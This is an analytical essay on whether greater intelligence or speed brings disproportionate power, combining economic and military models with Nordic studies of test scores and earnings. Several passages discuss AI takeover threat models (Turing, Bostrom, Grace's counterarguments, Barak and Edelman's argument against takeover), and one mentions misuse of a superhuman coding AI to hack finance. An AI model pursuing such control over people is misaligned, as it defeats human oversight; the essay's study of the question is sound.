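# Does more intelligence or speed bring disproportionate power? Evidence from people and organisations

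## What the question asks, and how it can be measured

Psychologists, economists and political theorists have long studied how far mental ability helps people gain wealth, office and influence, mostly in ordinary careers. Since the middle of the twentieth century, people who expect machines to outthink humans have also asked how much control such machines would gain. Both groups ask whether thinking better or faster brings power at all, and whether a modest advantage in thinking brings a disproportionately large advantage in power.

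People who expect a large effect usually start by comparing humans with other animals. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" and that muscles and teeth have little to do with it. The description of his 2014 book of the same title adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine far more intelligent than they are. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control.

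Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the smarter party often does not end up in charge, even when the difference in intelligence is very large. (The "x" stands for "existential".) Elephants, for example, do not rule gnats. People with an IQ of 130 earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is an advantage but far from dominance. Mensa, the society for people with high test scores, "isn't a major force in the world". Grace also doubts that humans' power over apes shows what intelligence alone can do, since humans may owe their success mostly to knowledge they share and accumulate. She adds that corporations outdo any single person but have not ended human control.

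Her most useful step is to separate two claims that people usually make together. Suppose Charlotte and David both want control over the same things.

- The compounding claim: if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will tend to have an even greater share later.
- The overtaking claim: if Charlotte is more intelligent than David, she will have a greater share later even though David starts with more.

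Grace knows of no good theoretical reason to expect greater intelligence to win out over other advantages. The two claims also work against each other. If control compounds strongly, a dull but well-placed David pulls away from a clever Charlotte unless her intelligence speeds up her gains enough to beat his head start. A rich family that grows richer for a century is evidence for compounding, but almost none for the value of intelligence. Supporting the overtaking claim requires a case where a party with fewer resources caught up because it thought better. Any forecast in which machines start with no property or office and end up in control depends on the overtaking claim.

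### Ability, speed, productivity and power

Intelligence tests measure cognitive ability, which is how well a person reasons, learns and solves unfamiliar problems compared with others. Similarly, a statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, think abstractly and learn quickly. Speed is how long a given mental task takes. Productivity is how much a person or group produces for a given amount of time or other resources, and it can rise while ability stays the same, as when a calculator lets a clerk multiply faster.

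Power is the capacity to bring about outcomes one wants, including against resistance, through money, office, force, knowledge or the cooperation of others. Theorists define it more or less broadly. Max Weber, as quoted by Social Theory Applied, defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will "despite resistance". Robert Dahl's definition, as worded by FutureLearn, is even narrower, and says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2021) argues that power is basically a relation between an agent and outcomes, and that power over other people is only one part of it. The definition chosen affects what counts as evidence. Grace imagines Alice, a stone-age genius who might struggle all day for a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of today who can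 order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can bring about far more than Alice could, though he may not be able to give anyone orders.

Some writers on AI define intelligence much more broadly than the test-makers do. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled ten definitions by psychologists into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been using a similar definition when a companion objected that it would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. In his May 2026 essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel accepts the objection and adds that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

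*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper on artificial agents, starts from the view that power is "the ability to achieve a range of goals". Combined with the definition of intelligence above, this turns "does intelligence bring power?" into "does the ability to achieve goals bring the ability to achieve goals?" The answer is yes by definition, so no evidence about Stalin or anyone else could change it.

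Legg and Hutter have a partial defence, because their definition covers many environments and Stalin commanded the Soviet state in only one. In unfamiliar environments with no party or police, he would achieve only what his own judgement and ruthlessness allowed. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a 2008 post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, offers another repair, which is to compare performance given the same resources. Natural selection took billions of years to produce eyes and wings, and human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would do far better. Similarly, a dictator's army counts as one of the resources he used to get his way.

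Both repairs separate the person from the position. Intelligence tests do this too, more crudely, by ignoring how much power a person already holds. But they also leave out much of what gets people ahead, such as charm and appetite for power. Patel says that if intelligence means handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes, the most powerful people plainly do not have the most of it, and that it may correlate less with extreme power than height does. A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how closely two quantities move together in a straight line. Patel gives no figures for either correlation. Bostrom uses a broader definition of intelligence that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word means, and evidence about intelligence in the narrow sense does not by itself refute a claim about the broad sense.

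### Power in oneself and power on loan

Patel attributes Trump's power to the hundreds of millions of people who consider the American government legitimate, and to the authority that government gives him. This is granted power, which a person holds because others recognise a right, an office or a claim to obedience, and could withdraw that recognition. Strength, skill and memory, by contrast, belong to the person. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, takes this distinction from a fantasy novel and describes granted power as a world full of locks to which one particular person is the key. A billionaire can move a fortune by signing a cheque, but only because a bank honours the signature.

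In this picture, intelligence is the ability to open locks without the proper key. In computer security this is called privilege escalation, which means gaining rights on a system that its owner never meant to give. The essay doubts that any individual in history has made a drastic and rapid jump of this kind, though its author suspects that a large enough lead in intelligence would allow one. It also holds that the growth of someone's power depends mainly on how much they already have. This supports Grace's compounding claim but gives very little support to the overtaking claim, at least within the human range.

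In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes separates natural powers, such as strength, prudence and eloquence, from instrumental ones, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people use to acquire more power. He thinks the greatest human power is that of many people united by consent in one person. He calls the sciences "small power" because only people who have learned a science can recognise it in someone else. Eloquence brings more power because it looks like prudence. If Hobbes is right, few physicists hold high office because followers can't recognise their ability, so the shortage is poor evidence about how much a physicist could do with the office.

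### Three senses of "disproportionate"

People who call the power of the clever disproportionate may mean any of three things.

**Output rises faster than ability.** Ten per cent more ability brings more than ten per cent more output. A programmer who worked twice as fast and earned three times as much would be an example.

**A few people hold most of the outcome.** This describes how wealth, votes or discoveries are distributed without identifying the cause. A lottery, for example, gives a few people a lot of money regardless of their ability.

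**A lead widens over time.** Hobbes compares power to falling bodies, "which the further they go, make still the more haste". A lead can widen as an absolute gap or as a share of the total. Suppose two savers have $200 and $100, and both earn 5% a year. After a year they have $210 and $105. The gap has grown from $100 to $105, but the richer saver still holds two thirds of the money. Grace's compounding claim is about shares, so it requires Charlotte's control to grow at a faster rate than David's.

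Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, though writers slide between them easily.

How much an advantage brings also depends on the task. Headroom is the distance between the best present performance and the best possible one, and Grace observes that some tasks have almost none. A competent adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better, and she guesses that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. A task may also have a bottleneck, a step that limits how fast or how well the whole job can be done, however good the other steps are. If a drug trial takes three years because patients need that long to fall ill or recover, a researcher who thinks ten times faster still has to wait. In a contest such as a lawsuit or an election, an advantage is relative, meaning that its value depends on being ahead of the rival. A small improvement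 can therefore decide the outcome, but an equal improvement on the other side cancels it. Grace imagines superb virtual prosecutors facing superb virtual defence lawyers, with no change in the results.

### Why "twice as smart" needs another measure

The first sense of "disproportionate" needs a scale on which doubling means something, as it does for speed and output but not for test scores. The earliest IQs were ratios of mental age to actual age, multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Psychologists have since given up mental age, which never suited adults. They now fit results to a bell curve with an average of 100, and in the United States they usually set the standard deviation (SD), the ordinary unit of spread, at 15 points. About 16% of people score more than one SD above average, and a little over 2% score more than two.

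A modern IQ therefore gives a person's place in a group, as Legg and Hutter stress, and the scale has no true zero. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. If everyone began reasoning twice as well, the next edition of the test would still set the average at 100. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with such relative scales by imagining the Wright brothers relying on a "Fly-Q" test normed on the average pigeon.

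Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, some easier to measure than others, which are described in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and works best on jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whether or not it is faster at other tasks. "Ten times" has a clear meaning for both speed and the number of minds, but the effects differ. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. For quality, according to the summary, it is not obvious what multiplying by ten would mean. Yudkowsky thinks we may only be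 able to rank minds by how well they do with the same resources, without saying by what factor one is better than another.

Another limit of human data is that, as Yudkowsky remarks, all figures on the market value of IQ compare humans with other humans. He asks what anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. If people are nearly identical on the full scale of possible minds, weak effects among them would be poor evidence about a mind far outside their range. Grace does not accept that premise. As she recalls, the gap between mediocre and top human performance is often large compared with the whole range below it, as in chess. Even if the human range is wide, extrapolating beyond it remains a guess.

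### One correlation, two stories

Suppose that ability and success both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4, a figure chosen only for illustration. The best guess of a person's success is then 0.4 times their ability, with both measured in standard deviations (SDs) from the average. Actual success varies around that guess with an SD of 0.92, because of everything else that affects it, such as luck, family, health and ambition.

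People 3 SD above average in success, roughly one in 740, have a mean ability only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 SD above average. That is an IQ of 118, and about one person in nine scores higher. These highly successful people would generally seem bright, but seldom dazzling, to anyone who met them.

The top 1% of success begins 2.33 SD above average. People 2 SD above average in ability are, on average, 0.8 SD above average in success, so they need another 1.53 SD from other factors to reach the top 1%. About 4.8% of them do. People of average ability need the full 2.33 SD from other factors, and about 0.6% reach the top 1%.

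| Ability | Average success | Chance of reaching the top 1% of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.6% |
| 1 SD above | 0.4 SD above | 1.8% |
| 2 SD above | 0.8 SD above | 4.8% |
| 3 SD above | 1.2 SD above | 11% |

So the person 2 SD up has about eight times the average person's chance of reaching the top 1%, but still fails to reach it 19 times out of 20. Only about one in six of the top 1% come from above the 2 SD mark, because more than forty people are below that mark for every one above it. Sceptics who cite the unremarkable averages at the top and believers who cite the eightfold odds are therefore both reading the same data correctly. Patel's remark that the physicists are not running the world is a sceptic's point, and it could be true even if a physicist had a much better chance than most people of running something.

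The table also shows that the answer depends heavily on which outcome is measured. Average success rises in equal steps of 0.4 SD, which is not disproportionate, while the chance of reaching the top rises in steps that keep getting larger.

The table cannot show how much of the link between the two quantities comes from selection, meaning who reaches a position, and how much comes from effect, meaning what that person then changes. Hobbes observed that people would rather be governed by someone with a reputation for prudence. If a country chose its rulers that way, they would be more prudent than average even if their prudence never improved a decision. Ability and office would be unrelated in a country that chose its rulers by lot, but a ruler's ability might still matter enormously there.

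## Models of how a small advantage grows or fades

How much a ruler's ability matters depends partly on what ruling involves. Economists have models in which a slightly better person earns or achieves far more than the next, while engineers and military theorists have models in which someone several times better barely gets ahead. These models can all be right because each applies only under certain conditions, and a person may face several of those conditions in a single career.

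### Markets that reward the slightly better

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen published a model of "superstars" to explain why a few performers earn enormous sums. The model applies when audiences will not accept two mediocre singers in place of one good one, and when a singer can reach more listeners without working proportionally harder. A better singer then earns more both by charging each listener more and by finding it worthwhile to serve more listeners.

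A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose listeners pay in proportion to a singer's quality, q, and the cost of serving m listeners rises as m^b, where b is greater than 1. A singer who chooses the most profitable audience then earns a profit proportional to

q^(b/(b − 1))

If b is 2, as it might be for a teacher who finds each extra pupil more trouble than the last, being 10% better brings 21% more profit. If b is 1.1, as it might be for a recording that costs little to copy, being 10% better brings 2.85 times the profit. If b is 1.01, a singer who is only 1% better earns 2.7 times as much. The model applies to work that one person can supply cheaply to many people, which rules out dentists and barbers. Where it does apply, a very large income is weak evidence that someone is much better than their competitors.

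In 2008 the economists Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, applied the same idea to chief executives, who have a firm in place of an audience. In their model, a manager of talent T raises a firm's earnings from a₀ to

a₁ = a₀ × (1 + C × T)

where C measures how much talent matters. The gain is a percentage, so it is worth more money in a larger firm. Larger firms therefore outbid smaller ones, and the best manager ends up running the largest firm. With the values that Gabaix and Landier estimate, pay rises with the cube root of the firm's own size and with the two-thirds power of the size of a typical large firm. A chief executive whose firm is twice as large as another's earns about 26% more, but if every firm doubles in size, every chief executive's pay doubles too.

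They then used pay to estimate differences in talent. The 250th-largest American firm was worth $25 billion, and a chief executive at that level earned $8.34 million. By their formula, if the firm could employ the country's best chief executive for a year at no extra cost, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million (0.5 × 0.975 × $8.34 million ÷ $25 billion). The 0.5 reflects how steeply firm size and talent fall down the rankings, and the 0.975 reflects the distance from rank 250 to rank 1. Yet in the same model the best chief executive earns 530% more than number 250.

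The reasoning behind the small figure is fairly sound. If a firm worth $25 billion declines to pay an extra $25 million for a better manager, its board must expect that manager to add less than 0.1% to its value. But this assumes that boards can recognise talent and pay what it is worth. Gabaix and Landier acknowledge that they measure only the market's estimate of talent, and that the true differences are "surely greater". Pay can also rise for reasons unrelated to talent. In their model, if a tenth of firms pay twice as much as similar firms, the pay of all chief executives roughly doubles.

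American executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, which the simplest version of the model cannot explain, but between 1980 and 2003 both pay and the value of large firms rose about sixfold. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, a follow-up by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, found that pay fell by 28% and firm value by 17% in 2007–2009, and that pay then rose by 22% and firm value by 19% up to 2011. This is good evidence that pay follows firm size, but much weaker evidence about how much managers differ in talent.

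The firm is the part of the model that matters for power. The same 0.016% is worth $4 million at a $25 billion company and $400 million at a company a hundred times larger. Most of what a chief executive controls is granted power, which comes with the post, so a slightly worse manager in the same post would control almost as much.

### Long chains of steps

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the O-rings, failed in the cold. The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model of production after them. Leaving machinery aside, expected output is

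n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when everything goes right, and each q is the share of the product's value that, on average, survives one worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product.

Because the q's multiply, small differences compound quickly. If a worker gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds only 0.6% of the time, a 62-fold difference.

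That advantage goes to someone who is better at every step, or to a team whose members are all better. Replacing one of a hundred 95% workers with a 99% worker makes the team succeed only about 4% more often, and even someone who never made a mistake would add only about 5%. Kremer's model therefore predicts that skilled people will work together, since a firm full of careful workers loses the most from a careless one and will pay the most to avoid hiring one. His examples include Charlie Parker playing with Dizzy Gillespie. He also calculates that if every worker in an economy became half as good at just two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output would fall by 75%, however good everyone was at everything else.

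Kremer's model applies only where extra workers cannot make up for a lack of skill. He assumes, for example, that two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks cannot replace one good one. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. This addition can explain why differences in skill go with modest wage gaps within a country but very large productivity gaps between countries.

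For a small difference in skill to matter this much, mistakes must also go unnoticed until it is too late to fix them. Kremer considers a variant in which workers inspect the product between stages. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Checking can remove most of the advantage of skill. Suppose workers notice every failed step and can retry it once. The 95% worker now gets each step right 99.75% of the time and finishes the 100-step job 78% of the time, while the 99% worker finishes it 99% of the time. The better worker is now less than 1.3 times as likely to finish as the other, down from 62 times without checking.

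Chains also make destruction easier than construction. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. His example is someone misusing an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. Such a person would have a great deal of power over banks, even if they couldn't run one.

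### Contests and compound growth

When two rivals compete for one prize, a standard formula, usually credited to the economist Gordon Tullock, gives the first rival's chance of winning as

a^r / (a^r + b^r)

Here a and b are the two rivals' abilities or efforts, and r measures how much these, rather than luck, decide the result. When r is 0, each rival wins half the time. A rival who is 10% better wins 52% of the time when r is 1 and 72% when r is 10. For a rival who is twice as good, the figures are 67% and 99.9%.

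Repeating a contest has much the same effect as raising r. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each round has about a 68% chance of winning a match of 101 rounds. The winner's gain depends on the prize. For example, a candidate who wins an election by one vote gets the whole office. Because the advantage is relative, the odds return to even if the other side also improves by 10%, which is why Grace finds it hard to say whether contests have much headroom.

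Compound growth needs no rival. A stock of money or influence that starts at x₀ and grows at rate g reaches x₀ × (1 + g)^t after t years. This formula can also be used to test the claim that Charlotte, who is more intelligent, will overtake David, who starts with more. Suppose she has a tenth of what he has, and her better judgement earns her 7% a year while he earns 5%. The time she needs to catch up is

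ln(10) / ln(1.07/1.05)

which is 122 years. After a 40-year career she would still have only about a fifth as much as David. If she could earn 50% a year, she would pass him in about six and a half years. So whether intelligence can beat a head start within a lifetime depends on how much it raises the growth rate, and on how long the higher rate lasts. High rates seldom last, because the best opportunities are limited and a large fortune cannot fit into small bargains.

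*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a whole economy in which automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. Growth speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last tasks that people still do slowly.

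### Slow steps

Slow tasks hold back individual jobs in the same way. Suppose someone speeds up a share p of a job by a factor s and leaves the rest alone. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of a job is thinking, someone who thinks ten times faster finishes it 1.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed, because the other half would still take just as long. If thinking made up 90% of the job, thinking ten times faster would make the whole job 5.3 times as fast. These figures follow from Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued for improving single processors instead of relying on many at once, since some work cannot be divided among them.

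Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but a fast thinker may take on a bigger one. Suppose someone spends four hours of an eight-hour day thinking and four hours waiting for results. If they thought ten times faster, they could do forty hours' worth of ordinary thinking in the same four hours. If the extra thinking needs no extra waiting, an ordinary colleague would need 44 hours to do the same work, so the gain is 5.5 times, compared with 1.8 times if the job stays the same. Speed therefore helps people who can choose their own problems more than it helps people with a fixed list of duties.

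Jones and Tonetti use a more general formula for an economy made up of many tasks, with outputs Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output cannot exceed that of the scarcest one, even if output from the others is unlimited. With two equal tasks and σ at one half, making one task ten times as productive raises total output to 1.8 times its original level, as in Amdahl's law.

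Their account of American business since 1950 suggests that such bottlenecks have mattered a great deal. They estimate that if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity (output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate depends on their model, and they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic". If it is roughly right, getting much better at the same few tasks achieves little compared with getting better at more tasks.

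A gain in one task can also help with others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, as in Kremer's model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on each of the rest and do them better. The order of the tasks matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI saves more work when the steps it can do are next to each other, and that its benefits do not always rise steadily with its quality.

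### Numbers and ceilings

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every fighter can aim at any enemy. Each side loses people at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing and to their quality. It follows that

fighting strength = quality × number²

In Lanchester's square-law model of combat, a force outnumbered three to one needs nine times the fighting quality to be an even match. The larger force fires three times as many shots and has three times as many people to lose, so the smaller force has to make up a factor of three twice. If 300 fighters meet 100 of the same quality and they fight to the end, the larger side has about 283 left.

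Lanchester's square law applies only where everyone can fight at once. Strength is then quality times the square of number, so a force that is twice as good can match only about 1.4 times as many opponents. In a narrow pass, where fighters meet one at a time, strength is quality times number, and the same force can match twice as many. A clever commander might therefore gain more by finding a narrow pass than by training the troops harder.

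Ability also achieves less where there is little headroom, or room to improve on present performance. If present performance is a fraction h of the best possible, nobody can improve on it by more than a factor of 1/h. Grace gives the example of a fork that is already 95% as good as a fork can be, which leaves room for an improvement of about 5%. She also sees little headroom in solving Rubik's cubes reliably and extracting calories from fuel. She expects plenty where people use clumsy methods. For example, it was perhaps predictable that calculators would beat people at arithmetic, since people can hold only a few digits in their heads, and Grace says she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics. She guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom, but she does not think this is obvious.

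The room for improvement can also depend on whether one measures a single step or the whole job. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time can improve by only one percentage point per step. But in a 100-step job where any mistake ruins the whole job, eliminating those errors raises the success rate from 37% to 100%.

### How far ahead anyone can plan

A task may also have little headroom because it is too hard for anyone. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they make any forecast useless, and Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman base an argument about power on this limit. They expect AI systems to surpass people in fields such as software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery. They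 doubt that this advantage would extend to running companies or countries, where strategies take years and depend on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict. Sophisticated forecasts easily beat simple ones over short periods, but their lead shrinks over longer ones, and past some horizon nobody does better than a rule of thumb.

Barak and Edelman sketch this as a curve and give no formula, but the usual account of chaos provides one. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e remains useful until the error reaches some limit E, which takes

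d × log₂(E/e) days

If forecast errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, and measuring everything a thousand times more accurately extends it by only about twenty. Each additional day therefore requires a larger increase in accuracy than the one before.

Barak and Edelman then imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. To do much better than the human, the AI chief executive would need strategies like a queen sacrifice in chess, which make sense only after working through a huge tree of possible moves and replies. Barak and Edelman think such strategies would usually fail because the world is less orderly than a chessboard. They also point out that Swedish chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than Swedish doctors. A commenter on the essay objected that an AI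 needs to find only one long plan that works. But the AI would also have to know in advance which plan would work, and the limit on prediction makes that difficult.

A better objection is that gaining power may not require long forecasts, because people can react to events instead. Someone balancing a broom on their palm doesn't need to know which way it will lean in a minute. If errors double every day, a person who makes a ten-day plan and never revises it ends up with 1,024 times the original error, while a person who corrects course every morning never has more than twice the original error.

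Another alternative is to hedge. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down, but can still make money by insuring thousands of them. Likewise, a gambler who wins 52.4% of even bets cannot predict the next one, but has about a 93% chance of being ahead after a thousand bets. An ambitious person can also gather resources that are useful in most futures, such as the riches, reputation and friends that Hobbes listed, without predicting which future will happen.

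These replies weaken the argument as a general limit on what intelligence can gain, though it still counts against elaborate schemes. They do not show that the AI-run firm would win. People with good tools can also react, hedge, save and check each step, much as Barak and Edelman's human chief executive does with AI advisers. The difference between the two firms would then depend mostly on how quickly and how well each reacts. A human who has to approve every move is a slow step of the kind Amdahl's law describes. The delay hardly matters for a decision that can wait a week, but it could matter a great deal in fighting off a cyberattack. The original argument is strongest for decisions such as starting a war, where correcting course afterwards may be impossible.

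### What the data should show

If these models describe real careers, firms and wars, they should produce recognisable patterns.

| Model | Where it should apply | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Superstar markets | Work that is cheap to supply to many people | A few people earn most of the money, though they are only slightly better than the runners-up |
| Matching managers to firms | Posts where talent adds a percentage to something large | Pay follows the size of firms, and swapping one top manager for another changes little |
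| O-ring production | Jobs that one uncaught mistake can ruin | Skilled people work together, and a star achieves less among weak colleagues |
| Contests | Prizes for beating a rival | Small leads win long matches, and the benefit disappears when rivals catch up |
| Compound growth | Gains that produce further gains | Early leads last for decades unless growth rates differ a lot |
| Amdahl's law | Fixed jobs with a slow step | Faster thinkers finish much sooner only where thinking takes up most of the time |
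| Lanchester's square law | Battles where everyone can fight at once | Small forces rarely win without a huge advantage in quality or a battlefield that limits numbers |
| Limited headroom | Tasks that people already do nearly perfectly | The best performers differ very little |
| Prediction horizon | Chaotic or crowded situations | Better forecasters lead over short periods but not over long ones |

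High pay at the top fits both superstar markets and the matching of managers to firms, but it also fits executives having too much say over their own pay. A chief executive's sudden death is more informative because it removes the person and leaves the firm in place. If Gabaix and Landier are right about how similar top managers are, a large firm that loses its chief executive and quickly hires another from the top few hundred should lose almost no value, apart from any loss from the disruption itself. A large and lasting fall in value would suggest that top managers differ far more than Gabaix and Landier's figure of 0.016% implies.

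## Test scores, earnings and high office

Researchers studying whether ability leads to money or high office need to measure ability before people gain either, because a good education or a demanding job might raise their scores. For decades, the armies of Sweden, Finland and Norway tested nearly every young man. Researchers can link those scores to tax records, company registers and lists of election candidates from decades later.

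### How the Nordic tests work

Conscripts take the timed tests in supervised groups at about 18. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) describes what the tests contain. Finland and Norway each use three subtests, on words, arithmetic, and patterns with a missing piece. Sweden gave the men discussed here four subtests, on following instructions, synonyms, picturing folded metal and technical comprehension. The armies keep the questions secret, so outsiders have published little on how good the tests are. In one comparison, scores on the Norwegian test correlated at 0.72 with scores on a standard IQ test.

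The armies convert the results to a nine-step scale, the stanine scale (short for "standard nine"). Step 5 holds the middle 20% of test takers. Steps 6, 7, 8 and 9 hold the next 17%, 12%, 7% and 4%, and steps 4 to 1 hold the same shares below the middle. Each step is half an SD wide, except the two end steps, which have no outer limit. Anyone more than 1.75 SD above average (an IQ above about 126) gets a 9.

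The scale therefore cannot separate a bright lawyer from a mathematical prodigy. Differences above that line may still matter in some careers. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes a study of children who were all in roughly the top 1% at age 13. Those at the one-in-10,000 level were considerably more likely than those near the cutoff to earn a doctorate, a patent or a tenured university post.

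A psychologist also interviews Swedish conscripts and gives them a second score from 1 to 9. Conscripts score higher for taking responsibility, initiative, persistence and emotional stability, and researchers usually call what is scored noncognitive or leadership ability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the psychologist sees the conscript's cognitive score before the interview, so the two scores are not fully independent.

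### Do the highest earners score highest?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of 59,387 Swedish men with their average wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Men with higher wages had clearly higher scores across most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at around 1 SD above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works.

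*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024), however, found that average ability rose fastest near the top of the earnings ranking, among more than 350,000 men in Finland and a similar number in Norway. The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher on average than men in the middle of the ranking, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%.

In all three countries, the top 1% of earners score on average roughly 1 SD above the middle. The disagreement is only about the shape of the curve within the best-paid tenth.

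In Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, the economist Tyler Cowen links the Finnish and Norwegian result to his claim that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. But about one man in six scores more than 1 SD above average, so an average score at that level is hardly extreme. A steeper curve at the top also doesn't mean that ability pays better there. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is farther from the average of the top 1% than from the middle, so an ordinary straight-line correlation looks steepest at the top when it is drawn against percentiles.

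The correlation of 0.4 used earlier for illustration shows this well. If earnings rank and ability both follow bell curves with correlation r, men whose earnings are s SDs above average have an average test percentile of

Φ(r × s / √(2 − r²))

where Φ converts SDs into percentiles. The table compares this with Finnish figures from Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an early draft on Finland alone.

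| Position in men's earnings | Average test percentile if r = 0.4 | Average test percentile in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 65 | 68 |
| Top 1% | 78 | 80 |

A plain correlation accounts for nearly all of the rise. It fits the data less well in the lower half of the earnings ranking, where Finnish scores are flat up to about the 40th percentile. Terviö guesses that people of all abilities end up at the very bottom because they are ill or have moved abroad without telling the authorities.

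The spread of scores doesn't fit the simple model either. In the model, the spread is the same at every earnings level. Among Finnish men, the middle half of scores covers about 1.5 SD for those with below-median earnings but only 0.9 SD for the top 1%. Bratsberg and colleagues likewise found almost none of the lowest scorers at the top. A low score seems to keep men out of the best-paid jobs more reliably than a high score gets them in.

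Terviö also found that men in the top 1% on the cognitive test spent 11% of their years between the ages of 35 and 45 among the best-paid 1% of all wage earners. That is a large advantage, even allowing for men of that age earning more than most people, but they still spent most of those years outside the top 1% of earners.

### What could explain the Swedish plateau?

If an ordinary correlation produces the Finnish curve, the Swedish curve is the one that needs explaining. Terviö's draft rules out several simpler explanations, as far as Finnish data can rule them out.

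The test scale does not explain the plateau. A cap at step 9 could flatten a curve, but the Finnish curve keeps rising on the same nine-step scale, and it barely changes when Terviö replaces the steps with much finer scores. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that the patterns subtest in Norway measures high scorers poorly and may have a ceiling. This would make a plateau more likely in Norway, but Bratsberg and colleagues found none.

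Age does not explain much. Terviö used earnings at ages 35 to 45 to match the Swedish study, and using 35 to 40 instead made little difference. A blog post, Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income*, suggests that ability takes time to raise pay, because the Swedish scores keep rising with pay among men 20 years into their careers but look flatter among men 10 years in. This is based on reading graphs rather than a formal test, and the main Swedish figures already cover the same ages as the Finnish ones.

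The Swedish study counts wages, while the Finnish one also counts income from running a business. Leaving that income out made little difference to the Finnish results. The Finnish statistics office also replaces every wage in the top 1% with the median of that group, which should, if anything, flatten the Finnish curve.

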